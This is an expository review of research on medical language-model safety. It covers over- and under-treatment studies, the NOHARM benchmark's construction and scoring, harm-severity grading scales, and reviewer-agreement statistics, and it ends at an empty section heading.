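Language models sometimes recommend less than physicians do. *Evaluating the Performance and Safety of Large Language Models* (Mondal, Naskar and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with three physicians on the records of 50 patients with type 2 diabetes in West Bengal, India. Two members of the research team wrote reference plans based on American guidelines, and a third compared the drugs in each plan with the reference. GPT-4 listed an average of 0.40 unnecessary drugs per patient, and the physicians listed 0.68. But GPT-4 also left out 1.76 necessary drugs per patient, compared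 with the physicians' 1.15. Its plans contained about 0.9 fewer drugs than the physicians' plans, and roughly two-thirds of that difference was necessary drugs. GPT-4 may have listed fewer unnecessary drugs simply because it listed fewer drugs overall. The reference plans also reflected one team's reading of the guidelines, and the three physicians were less consistent with one another about unnecessary drugs than about missing drugs or doses.

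A single plan can include unnecessary interventions and omit needed ones. He, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, trained three small models on outpatient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. In one example, the best model wrote a plan for a 68-year-old man with diabetes and high blood lipids at a follow-up visit. It suggested insulin and C-peptide tests that his physician had not ordered and left out the cholesterol drug that the physician had prescribed. Five endocrinologists reviewed 300 of the models' recommendations, and 32 (10.7 percent) were judged potentially risky by at least one of them, for reasons such as overtreatment. The article doesn't give a separate figure for overtreatment. The share that most of the endocrinologists would have called risky is probably below 10.7 percent.

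Gourabathina and colleagues measured overuse separately from harm and tested whether how a patient speaks affects it. They rewrote cases to make the patient sound more emotional or more hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender. These changes often widened the gap between the models and the physicians in how much unneeded care they recommended. On cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after rewriting, the physicians' accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, while the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell by 13.0 points. A reviewer who approves a recommendation for one patient can't assume the model would give the same advice to another who described the same symptoms more anxiously.

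Newer models may be more restrained, but the evidence is weaker. *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem* (Van Oyen, 2026) reports a test of 20 models on 900 simulated patients. The six highest-scoring models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sent 27 to 29 percent of the harmless cases for prompt attention and missed 1.9 to 2.5 percent of the serious ones. GPT-5.2, an older model, sent 40 percent of the harmless cases for prompt attention. Van Oyen runs Cortico, which sells AI software for patient intake, and the test labeled cases by the recorded severity of each disease instead of by clinicians' judgment of each case. The figures are a good reason to run an independent study, but they are less useful as an estimate of overuse.

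If the rates held in practice, unneeded referrals would greatly outnumber needed ones, because most patients who contact a clinic are not seriously ill. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of them with a serious condition, a model that referred 28 percent of the harmless cases and missed 2 percent of the serious ones would refer 266 people unnecessarily and 49 correctly.

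## Scoring missing and unneeded actions together

A benchmark that counts only omissions favors models that recommend everything, while one that counts only unnecessary interventions favors models that recommend nothing. NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) counts both kinds of error on the same cases. Wu and colleagues had physicians rate a long list of possible actions for each case in advance, so they can score a new model's plan against the list without asking physicians to read the plan.

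The team released the first version in December 2025 and a heavily revised one in July 2026. The revision changed the scoring formulas and the set of models, so figures from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### From 16,399 consultations to 4,249 actions

The generalists' questions to specialists come from Stanford Health Care. The team started with 16,399 consultations and kept the 4,356 that were recent and had an answer. Three physicians picked 149 candidates from these and changed details such as ages and laboratory values to protect the patients' identities. Specialists then reviewed the cases and the recommended care, and in 61 percent of cases they made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing details. The final set has 10 cases in each of 10 specialties.

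The specialists also reviewed 20 possible changes to each case, such as an extra item in the patient's history, and chose 10 that should not affect the advice. This produced 1,000 variants, for a total of 1,100 test items including the original cases. A model that changes its advice between variants of the same case is reacting to an irrelevant detail.

To build the menus, the team asked eight language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, for both appropriate and inappropriate recommendations on each case. The models produced 17,278 recommendations. A physician merged the duplicates with the help of two models, which left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. The team needed the inappropriate recommendations to detect unneeded actions as well as omissions.

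Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings. Their nine-point scale combines the RAND/UCLA method with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm. A rating of 7, 8 or 9 means that the patient should have the action and that omitting it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. A rating of 3, 2 or 1 means that the patient should not have the action and that performing it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean that it is uncertain whether the patient should have the action, and they carry no harm level. An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops one level.

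One number thus records both whether the action is right and how much harm the wrong choice could do, although a clearly wrong action may do little harm. A rater who is certain that the caller doesn't need a repeat urine test once her symptoms have gone can't score it below 3, because a 2 means moderate harm, and might well give it a 5.

### Scoring the caller's report

Each model writes its plan in free text. A language model lists the actions in the plan and matches them to the menu, and another model checks the result. Each action has a weight of 1 if the possible harm is mild, 8 if it is moderate and 24 if it is severe. Uncertain actions have a weight of one-third.

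Let A be the total weight of the appropriate actions that the plan recommends, and M the weight of the appropriate actions that it misses. Let I be the weight of the inappropriate actions that it recommends, and U the weight of the uncertain ones. The July version uses three formulas:

- Precision = A ÷ (A + I + U)
- Recall = A ÷ (A + M)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A plan's precision falls when it includes actions the patient doesn't need, and its recall falls when it leaves out needed ones. The main score, F1, is an average of the two that is closer to the lower one.

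The table applies the weights to the report on the woman with the urinary infection, which recommended antibiotics and a CT scan. The menu and ratings are invented, and a real menu would be much longer.

| Possible action | Ratings | Result | Weight | In the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe a short course of antibiotics | 8, 8, 8 | Appropriate, moderate | 8 | Yes |
| Ask what happened when she took penicillin | 8, 8, 8 | Appropriate, moderate | 8 | No |
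| Tell her to seek care if she gets a fever or back pain | 9, 9, 8 | Appropriate, moderate | 8 | No |
| Advise her to drink more water | 7, 7, 7 | Appropriate, mild | 1 | No |
| Send a urine culture | 5, 5, 6 | Uncertain | 1/3 | No |
| Prescribe an opioid for the pain | 2, 2, 2 | Inappropriate, moderate | 8 | No |
| Order a CT scan | 2, 2, 2 | Inappropriate, moderate | 8 | Yes |

Here A is 8, I is 8, U is 0 and M is 17. Precision is 50 percent, recall is 32 percent and F1 is 39 percent.

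Deleting the CT scan would raise F1 to 48 percent. Keeping the scan and adding the warning about fever would raise it to 65 percent, even though the two errors have the same weight. Adding the warning increases A and reduces M, whereas deleting the scan only reduces I. A developer who wants a higher score would therefore gain more by adding missing actions than by removing unneeded ones of the same weight.

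Uncertain actions barely affect the score. Adding the urine culture would lower F1 from 39.0 to 38.7 percent, and it would take 24 uncertain actions to match the penalty for one CT scan. A plan that recommended everything in the table, including the opioid and the scan, would score 75 percent, almost twice the original report's score. Real menus may contain a larger share of harmful actions, which would lower this score, but the example shows that F1 alone does not rule out the strategy of recommending everything.

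A single rater can also change the score considerably. One of the three gave the fever warning an 8, so it counts as moderate. If that rater had given it a 9, as the other two did, the warning's weight would have tripled to 24 and the report's F1 would have fallen to 28 percent.

### Safety, Completeness and Restraint

The first version had three separate scores instead of F1. Safety added up the harms from omissions and inappropriate actions in each case, with weights of 1 for mild, 5 for moderate and 25 for severe. The total was capped, so errors past the cap didn't change the score. Completeness was the counterpart of recall and measured how much of the appropriate care a plan included. Restraint was the counterpart of precision, but it penalized only uncertain actions. Inappropriate actions counted only against Safety.

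The caller's report shows why that definition of Restraint measured overuse poorly. Its errors would add up to 16 under Safety, before any cap: 5 each for the scan, the unasked question and the missing warning, and 1 for the advice about water. Although one of its two recommendations was a needless scan, it would still get a perfect Restraint score because it recommended nothing uncertain. Precision in the July version corrects this by including inappropriate actions.

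The three scores made the trade-off between doing too much and doing too little easy to see. Across 176 models and combinations of models, Completeness fell steadily as Restraint rose. Safety was highest at intermediate levels of Restraint and lower at both ends, as expected if very restrained models leave out necessary care and very unrestrained ones add harmful care.

The team also prompted some models either to avoid actions or to recommend as many as possible. The prompt to recommend more raised GPT-5's Safety score but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's. GPT-5 had apparently been recommending too few actions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was already recommending enough. A hospital that used the same instruction for every model could therefore make some of them less safe. It also could not judge a model's safety from the length of its plans, because the average number of actions a model recommended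 did not correlate with its number of harmful errors.

Prompts had mixed effects in the July version too. An example answer that encouraged completeness improved the scores of general-purpose models but lowered those of clinical tools, which search medical literature or guidelines before they answer. Wu and colleagues suspect that the clinical tools already have carefully adjusted instructions. The *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, published by ARISE, the Stanford and Harvard research network behind the benchmark, describes running the test at several response lengths for this kind of comparison.

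### Results from July 2026

The July version tested 45 language models and four clinical tools, and its main analysis covers 20 recent models and all four tools. The share of cases in which a system's advice could have led to severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent. These figures were calculated as if someone followed the advice exactly and added nothing to it, and no patient was treated based on that advice.

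Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical physician who does nothing in every case. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37 percent of cases. The worst system's rate was about a third lower, and the best system's was about 92 percent lower. The baseline is useful because an error rate of 24.6 percent sounds alarming by itself, and because some patients with these problems wait a long time for a specialist.

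Omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of severe errors, and nearly all the models had lower recall than precision. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, puts the omission share at 76.6 percent, but that figure comes from the first version, which tested 31 systems, and covers harmful errors of every severity. The two percentages therefore don't show that omissions became more common between versions.

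The do-nothing baseline also shows that the finding about severe omissions depends on only 37 percent of the cases. Doing nothing omits every appropriate action, so a model can make a severe omission only in the cases where the baseline fails. In the other cases, it can make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous. The balance between the two kinds of error therefore depends on the actions listed for each case as well as on the models. A benchmark with more patients who needed to be left alone would probably find that dangerous recommendations made up a larger share of severe errors.

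This may partly explain why NOHARM seems to conflict with the studies in which models recommended too many admissions, scans and referrals. Those models answered yes-or-no questions about particular kinds of care, whereas a model in NOHARM has to generate each action itself from dozens that might apply, and the score barely penalizes it for uncertain extra actions. The patients also differ, because a physician had already found each NOHARM case puzzling enough to ask a specialist.

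A baseline that recommends everything would usefully complement one that does nothing. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, which describes the test on simulated patients that Van Oyen reported, compares models with a policy of escalating every patient. Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest-scoring of its 20 models, did worse than that policy. NOHARM's main results include no equivalent comparison.

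All the systems did worse on the variants than on the original cases, even though the correct advice was the same. The clinical tools' performance fell less than that of the general-purpose models. Having one model review another's advice helped. In the first version, the odds of reaching the top quarter for Safety were 5.9 times as high for combinations with one or more reviewing models as for single models, and groups of different models did better than copies of the same one. The July version also reports improvements for general-purpose models, but Wu and colleagues warn that combining models without regard to their order or strength can make the advice worse.

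### Rankings and advertisements

The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of potentially severe error, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. Their makers have nevertheless advertised their rankings. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports first place, with an F1 of 86.15 percent and potential for severe harm in 2.9 percent of cases, which matches the lowest rate in the study. AMBOSS's *AI Mode* had also claimed first place overall in the study's first version, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Safety score.

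Doximity, which sells an AI assistant for physicians, made a similar announcement. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) puts the company's tool ahead of OpenEvidence's. The October version of the post, *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026), no longer mentions OpenEvidence.

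OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Lazarus that a rigorous study would not let companies ask for their systems to be retested, and pointed out that the benchmark had not been peer reviewed. Wu and colleagues can partly answer the first objection, because they asked the clinical tools' companies not to retain any test data and kept some cases private. When they deliberately trained two models to memorize the public cases, both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, so memorization would have been easy to spot. This check would not detect whether a company had improved its product more generally after seeing its first score, though such an improvement might also benefit patients.

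The clinical tools' lead over general-purpose models may not hold on other tests. Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study by Krithik Viswanath and colleagues, in which general-purpose models did better than clinical tools in all three evaluations. The tests measured different things, so both results could be correct. A hospital choosing a product would need to test it on cases like its own.

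### Weak points in the design

The raters considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost or the burden on the health system. Wu and colleagues reply that many wasteful actions end up in the uncertain category. That is probably true, but uncertain actions count only a third as much as a mild error and don't affect the rate of severe harm. A model that ordered a dozen low-value tests for every patient could still look safe, so NOHARM is much better at measuring dangerous advice than waste.

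The three physicians' ratings fell within two points of one another for 95.5 percent of the actions rated appropriate or inappropriate. This figure may overstate their agreement because it excludes the actions classed as uncertain, where opinions are likely to differ most. An action rated 2, 5 and 8, for example, would presumably be classed as uncertain.

The 95.5 percent is also not corrected for chance. Three raters who all thought an action appropriate, and picked 7, 8 or 9 at random, would always be within two points of one another. One might be recording a mild harm and another a severe one, which has 24 times the weight. Wu and colleagues took the two-point rule from the RAND/UCLA method, but they also report that in 84 percent of cases, all three ratings were identical or two were identical and the third was one point away. Random ratings of 7, 8 or 9 would meet that stricter standard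 about 56 percent of the time, so the physicians agreed on severity more than chance would predict, but by less than one would think from the 95.5 percent figure.

Requiring a unanimous rating for severe harm prevents a single rater from deciding that an error is severe. Wu and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that judgments of severe harm are "inherently noisy". The requirement also makes the published rates lower than they would be under a majority vote. If two specialists think omitting a test could kill a patient and the third thinks it could cause moderate harm, the omission does not count as severe.

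The menu limits what the benchmark can detect. If none of the eight models proposed an action, helpful or harmful, including it in a plan doesn't change the plan's score, since precision covers only recommendations that match the menu. Wu and colleagues used several models, and asked them for bad advice as well as good, to make such gaps less likely. The gaps could still grow as new models suggest actions the older ones did not, and they could count against a physician whose sensible plan none of the eight models proposed.

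A plan can also lose points for something it only implies. If a report told the caller to start nitrofurantoin and to call back if she was no better, a physician might assume that she should also call about a fever, but the software could mark the fever warning as omitted. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their software is strict about this, and that many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. They argue that the strictness applies to every system equally, but it probably lowers the scores of systems that spell everything out less than those of other systems.

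Finally, the cases are outpatient questions that puzzled a primary care physician, and the raters mostly practice in academic medical centers. The results may not apply to hospital patients or to routine visits like the caller's.

### The trial with 101 physicians

The first version also used the menus to compare models with 10 physicians on a subset of the cases. The physicians scored below the best model on Safety and below the average model on Completeness, and did not differ on Restraint.

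For the July version, 101 board-certified American generalists each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they chose, including AI. The team varied the order so that practice or tiredness would affect the three conditions about equally, and scored the 606 plans the same way as the models' plans.

The physicians' plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not. Some physicians who had access to the AI did not use it, and the gap was wider when plans were compared by whether the physician had actually used AI. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the physicians chose whether to use the AI. Those who did may have been more diligent, or may have had cases that were easier to get help with.

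Physicians with AI still scored lower than the leading models alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the AI, and those who exchanged more did no better. They often left out GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations and sometimes included appropriate actions that it had missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that plans combining the appropriate actions from both would have scored higher than either the physicians or the AI. This would be hard to do in practice, because physicians would have to recognize which of the AI's suggestions were worth adding without seeing the specialists' ratings.

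Some of the gain from AI may also come from fuller writing rather than better decisions. Wu and colleagues consider it plausible that neither physicians nor models see comprehensive counseling and follow-up as their job, even though they were instructed to include it. A generalist who always tells patients when to call back may not write that in a study plan, and would lose points for leaving it out. The trial measured only written plans, so it can't show whether patients would have received different care.

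When physicians could use any resource, they used OpenEvidence in 22.3 percent of responses and all other outside AI chatbots together in 19.8 percent, according to an OpenEvidence press release (2026). That condition had 202 responses, so the counts were about 45 and 40. Popularity is weak evidence of quality, though the company presents it as a sign of quality. Wu and colleagues found that only some of the tools physicians chose were associated with better plans, in an analysis they had not planned in advance.

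## Grading how much an error matters

A plain count of errors requires no judgment of severity, but it gives the error about the caller's soft abdomen the same weight as the omission of her allergy. Reviewers grade severity to distinguish such errors. A grade can combine up to three judgments: how bad the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether somebody would correct the error before it caused harm. NOHARM counts a severe harm 24 times as heavily as a mild one, so its scores depend on how physicians graded each harm.

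The needless CT scan and the missing allergy could both kill the caller, since radiation can cause a fatal cancer and a penicillin can cause a fatal allergic reaction. Reviewers who graded only the worst possible harm would treat the two errors as equal, although a single scan very rarely causes cancer. Reviewers who graded only the most likely harm might also treat them as equal, because neither error would harm most women in her position. A useful grade has to reflect both the severity and the probability of the harm.

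The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes standard forms for reporting mistakes in care. Its *Users' Guide and Glossary* (2022) distinguishes incidents, which reach the patient, from near misses, which do not. If a physician deletes a needless CT scan from the report before signing it, the error is a near miss. Reviewers of AI-generated reports usually grade the harm an error could do if nobody corrected it, so that the grade reflects the quality of the draft and not the alertness of the person signing it. However, an omission is harder to notice than a needless scan, so if the two have the same grade, the omission is more likely to reach the patient.

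### Scales and their levels

Most severity scales come from research on injuries that have already happened. Users of AHRQ's (2022) form for diagnostic errors classify the effect on the patient and record separately whether they expect it to be permanent. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guide to reporting such research, quotes a version of the NCC MERP index, which a US council on medication errors developed, and a scale from the Harvard Medical Practice Study.

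Kornblith, an emergency physician, adapted an eight-level AHRQ scale to grade text instead of injuries, with each level describing harm an error could cause. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, had physicians rate the likelihood and extent of harm separately. *Performance stability despite iteration*, a test of language models on Chinese licensing examinations, used only two levels.

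The last column of the table applies each scale to an invented outcome in which a colleague prescribes pivmecillinam to the caller, who has a severe allergic reaction. Emergency treatment saves her, and she recovers fully within a week.

| Scale | Levels, from least to most harm | Grade for the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| AHRQ form for diagnostic errors | None, mild, moderate, severe, death | Severe |
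| Adapted AHRQ scale | 0 no harm; 1 distress or brief discomfort; 2 additional treatment; 3 temporary harm; 4 permanent harm; 5 lifelong injury or disfigurement; 6 severe permanent harm; 7 death | 3 |
| NCC MERP, harmful categories | E temporary harm; F temporary harm needing care or a longer hospital stay; G permanent harm; H life-saving treatment needed within an hour; I death | H |
| Harvard Medical Practice Study | Recovery within 1 month; 1–6 months; 6–12 months; permanent disability of up to 50%; permanent disability above 50%; death | Recovery within 1 month |
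| Likelihood and extent | Likelihood: low, medium, high. Extent: none, mild or moderate, severe or death | Extent: severe or death |
| Two levels | Low risk, high risk | High risk |

The same reaction can get the second-highest grade on the NCC MERP index and the lowest on the Harvard scale. The Harvard scale measures how long an impairment lasts, while the NCC MERP index also reflects how urgently the patient needed help. "Severe" may therefore mean quite different things in different studies.

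In the adapted AHRQ scale, Kornblith's definition of level 4 includes lifelong injury, which is also level 5. The definition of every level above 0 begins with "potential for" but doesn't specify how probable the harm must be, so a reviewer who took it literally could give almost any drug error a 7.

Graders often disagree even when they know what happened to the patient. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales in rating patient safety events* (2015) describes surveys in which safety managers graded nine scenarios with two versions of AHRQ's scale. On three scenarios, fewer than 60 percent of the managers chose the same grade. With one version, they had trouble separating additional treatment from temporary harm (levels 2 and 3 of the adapted scale). In *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, nine clinicians who graded 400 cases agreed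 most about deaths and least about mild harm. This matters for AI-generated reports because most of their errors get low grades.

Kornblith alone graded every error in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. The errors averaged 0.57 out of 7, with averages of 0.70 for inaccuracies, 0.67 for omissions and 0.42 for hallucinations. Only three errors scored 4 or more. Two were omissions, one of an emergency stroke alert and the other of an eye pressure measurement. The highest score, a 6, went to a hallucination in which GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. GPT-4 was filling in a passage redacted for privacy, so the error might not have occurred with a complete note.

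An average on this scale is hard to interpret because one potential death counts the same as seven episodes of mild distress. The number of errors above a threshold is more informative, but it is usually so small that it can vary a lot by chance.

### Ward round records for 256 poisoned patients

Zhu, Pan and colleagues used a similar scale in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward Round Records* (2026), a study of 256 patients with acute poisoning at a hospital in Hubei, China. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each used a patient's first two sets of notes to write the record of the senior physician's first ward round, which sets out the diagnosis and treatment plan. Three senior emergency physicians compared these records, and the senior physician's original, with the earlier notes. They did not know who or what had written each record.

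The physician reviewers marked omissions, inaccuracies (information from the notes that the writer had recorded wrongly) and fabrications (content that contradicted the notes or did not appear in them). They also graded potential harm from 0 to 7.

| Average per record, unless stated | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Original charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
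| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| All errors | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Harm score per record | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Harm score per error | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| Records scoring 4 or more | 5 of 256 | 8 of 256 | 2 of 256 |

The models made many more errors than the physicians, and omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference. The average error was about equally harmful whether a model or a physician wrote the record, so the models' records scored higher for harm mainly because they contained more errors. The models invented no more than the physicians did, but some of the physicians' apparent fabrications may have been true, because they had seen the patients.

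The article reports that high-harm records were significantly more common for the models (p = 0.02) and that average harm scores did not differ (p = 0.38), but its own figures support the opposite conclusions. A standard test on 5, 8 and 2 records out of 256 gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the difference in high-harm records could easily be chance. The differences in average harm scores are far too large to be chance.

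The reviewers also rated the quality of each record out of 25. DeepSeek scored highest, with 24.14 to the physicians' 23.86, although its records had the most errors and the most high-harm cases. Its lead came from fuller lists of alternative diagnoses and fuller discussion of prognosis.

Some of the most harmful errors were poor judgments about care. The models overestimated how severe some poisonings were, which could lead to overtreatment, and assigned some critically ill patients too low a level of nursing. The article gives one such nursing order as an example of fabrication, but it is a bad recommendation, not an invented fact. The physicians' mistakes included copying errors and writing milligrams for grams.

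### Likelihood and extent in intensive care

Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, recommend a breathing mask or high-flow oxygen through the nose for intensive care patients. The team selected 20 of its recommendations, deliberately including difficult cases, for three critical care physicians to review. The physicians found 19 consistent with guidelines but agreed with only 13.

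The physicians rated the likelihood and extent of potential harm from errors in 11 cases. They judged harm unlikely in seven, moderately likely in three and highly likely in one. They rated the extent as no harm in four cases, mild or moderate harm in five, and severe harm or death in two.

Rating the severity and likelihood of harm separately is a good idea, but the article reports only totals for each rating. Readers can't tell whether the one case with a high likelihood of harm was also one of the two in which the patient could have died. If it was, the system made a dangerous error in one of 20 cases. If both potentially fatal cases were unlikely to lead to harm, the result is much less alarming. A table pairing the two ratings for each case would have shown this.

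### Severity by category in an orthodontic audit

Another approach is to decide in advance how severe each type of error is. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five language models 100 orthodontic questions. Forty-five of the questions mentioned something invented, such as a bracket system or measurement, to test whether the models would treat it as real.

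Allaf and Ozcan sorted errors into three tiers according to what a clinician might do in response. The clinical tier covered errors that could change treatment, such as invented protocols and outdated clinical claims. The operational tier covered invented appliances, which they expected to waste time and money. The epistemic tier covered references that nobody could find and discoveries credited to the wrong person, which make an answer harder to check. Software applied most of these rules. They judged the 53 answers that contained unsourced numbers themselves and moved the nine with wrong numbers to the clinical tier. No clinician outside the team graded any answer. The table shows the percentage of each model's 100 answers with each kind of error.

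| Model | Any hallucination | Clinical tier | Operational tier | Epistemic tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 10 | 17 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 11 | 15 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 15 | 23 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 13 | 20 | 94 |
| Llama 3.3 | 100 | 16 | 23 | 100 |

Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the overall rate and the clinical rate rank the models differently, but only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o swap places, and they are within two points of each other on both measures. The more important change is that the gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 27 points on the overall rate to 6 on the clinical rate. No two models differed significantly in the clinical tier, although the test was too small to rule out a real difference of 6 points.

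Most of the 27-point gap comes from references. Llama 3.3 gave an average of 10.8 references per answer, and the software found no record of 48.9 percent of them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average of 3.0, and the software found no record of 15.8 percent of them. A clinic that chose a model by its overall rate would largely be choosing the one that gives the fewest references. The overall rate also includes 78 answers that count as hallucinated only because a database request failed.

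The clinical rate depends heavily on which errors Allaf and Ozcan counted as clinical. Across all five models it is 13.0 percent. Moving invented appliances into the clinical tier would raise it to 24.8 percent. There is a good argument for doing so, because an orthodontist might plan treatment around a device that does not exist. Under the six definitions they tried, the rate ranged from 11.4 to 43.6 percent.

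The rate also depends on the questions. Of the 65 answers in the clinical tier, 60 responded to questions with an invented element. An invented protocol could put an answer in that tier, but an invented reference could not. The results are therefore better evidence of how the models handle false premises than of how often they would endanger patients.

### One omission, several grades

Reviewers using fixed categories don't have to imagine what would happen to each patient, but the categories ignore the patient's circumstances. In the licensing examination study, any misjudgment of a patient's allergy history counted as high risk. By that rule, the missing penicillin allergy would be high risk whatever drug the caller received.

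A reviewer who grades the omission on its own faces a different problem, because the report recommends "a short course of antibiotics" without naming one, and the physician never asked how the woman had reacted to penicillin. The table gives invented grades on the adapted AHRQ scale.

| Drug prescribed | Earlier reaction to penicillin | Most likely harm | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin | Any | 0 | 0 |
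| Pivmecillinam | An itchy rash | 1 | 2 |
| Pivmecillinam | A severe, sudden reaction | 3 | 7 |

The report is identical in every row, but the grade for the omission ranges from 0 to 7. The grade depends on the prescription, which has not been written yet, and on the reaction, which nobody has described. The 0 for nitrofurantoin applies only to this infection, because the allergy would still be missing from the chart and another physician could later prescribe a penicillin.

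The AHRQ scales were designed for events whose outcomes reviewers could look up, and even these can be hard to grade. In *Characteristics and consequences of falls, and preventive interventions in hospitalised patients*, reviewers struggled to decide whether patients' injuries were permanent. A reviewer of an AI-generated report also has to predict the injury, and different reviewers may make different assumptions about what would be prescribed.

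Instructions can reduce the guesswork by fixing the scenario. For example, reviewers could assume that a colleague has only the report and prescribes any drug that guidelines allow for this infection. The omission would then get the same grade whether or not the clinic used nitrofurantoin, though the grade would overstate the average harm. Reviewers could also record likelihood and extent as a pair, and mark a case as impossible to grade. AHRQ's form and the Harvard scale both have an option for ungradable cases, but the adapted scale does not. To deal with this uncertainty, NOHARM instead counts a harm as severe only if all three physicians call it severe.

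None of these studies tested its grades against what happened to patients. Zhu and colleagues had no outcome data, and outcome data could have tested only the grades for the original charts, because the models' records never guided anyone's care. A hospital could run a similar test on old mistakes in its own charts by having physicians grade each mistake without knowing what happened next, then comparing the grades with the patients' later records.

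## How far reviewers agree

Two physicians who read the same AI-generated report rarely mark exactly the same errors. If their marks differ a lot, a study's error rate depends on who did the reading. Researchers therefore have two or more reviewers check the same reports independently, then calculate how far they agree. Several statistics measure agreement, and they can give very different figures for the same marks.

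### Measures of agreement

| Measure | Calculation | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Share of items on which the reviewers gave the same answer | A quick check when errors are common |
| Cohen's kappa | (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where chance depends on how often each reviewer marks | Marks by two reviewers |
| Positive agreement | 2 × marks in common ÷ all the marks the two reviewers made | Marks of rare errors |
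| Gwet's AC1 | The same formula as kappa, but with chance agreement set at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items marked | Marks, alongside other measures |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance) | Marks or scores by any number of reviewers, even if some are missing |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between reports | Scores |

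Marks are yes-or-no decisions, so kappa and positive agreement suit them. A score, such as 4 out of 5 for accuracy, needs a measure that treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. The ICC does this, and alpha can. Ordinary kappa treats both pairs as equally different, but weighted kappa gives partial credit when scores are close. Fleiss' kappa extends ordinary kappa to more than two reviewers.

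### A worked example

Suppose two physicians check the same 1,000 sentences and each marks 20 as unsupported. If they have 10 marked sentences in common, each has marked another 10 that the other did not, and neither has marked the remaining 970.

The two physicians gave the same answer for 980 of the 1,000 sentences, so raw agreement is 98 percent. But two people who each marked 20 sentences at random would be expected to agree on 96.08 percent. They would both mark a given sentence 0.04 percent of the time (0.02 × 0.02) and both leave it blank 96.04 percent of the time (0.98 × 0.98). The physicians' agreement is 1.92 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 3.92, so kappa is 0.49. Alpha is also 0.49.

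Positive agreement is 50 percent, because the 10 sentences that both reviewers marked account for 20 of the 40 marks. Chance agreement under AC1 is only 3.92 percent (2 × 0.02 × 0.98), which gives an AC1 of 0.98.

The table compares this example with two others, also of 1,000 sentences.

| | Each marks 20, 10 in common | Each marks 20, none in common | Each marks 500, 490 in common |
|---|---|---|---|
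| Raw agreement | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Positive agreement | 50% | 0% | 98% |
| AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

When errors are rare, raw agreement and AC1 mostly reflect the sentences that both physicians left unmarked. Two physicians who agreed on none of their errors would still get an AC1 of 0.96, because both left the same 960 sentences unmarked. Neither figure is a reliable guide to whether a second physician would find the same errors.

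Kappa depends on how common errors are, so comparing kappas from studies with very different error rates is misleading. The physicians disagree on 20 sentences in both the original example and the one with 500 marks each, but kappa is 0.49 in the first and 0.96 in the second, where errors are common. Kappa is also imprecise when errors are rare. In the original example, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.71. The notes in the CREOLA study averaged 29 sentences, so even this much precision would take about 35 notes with two reviewers each.

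For marks, a study should report positive agreement and kappa, together with the number of items marked by both reviewers, by each alone and by neither. From those four counts, readers can calculate every other measure and see how much the error rate depends on the counting rule. In the example, the rate is 1 percent if both physicians must mark an item, 2 percent if one physician does the marking, and 3 percent if either mark is enough. For OmitEHR, requiring both clinicians to agree halved the number of omissions.

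### Scores averaged over several physicians

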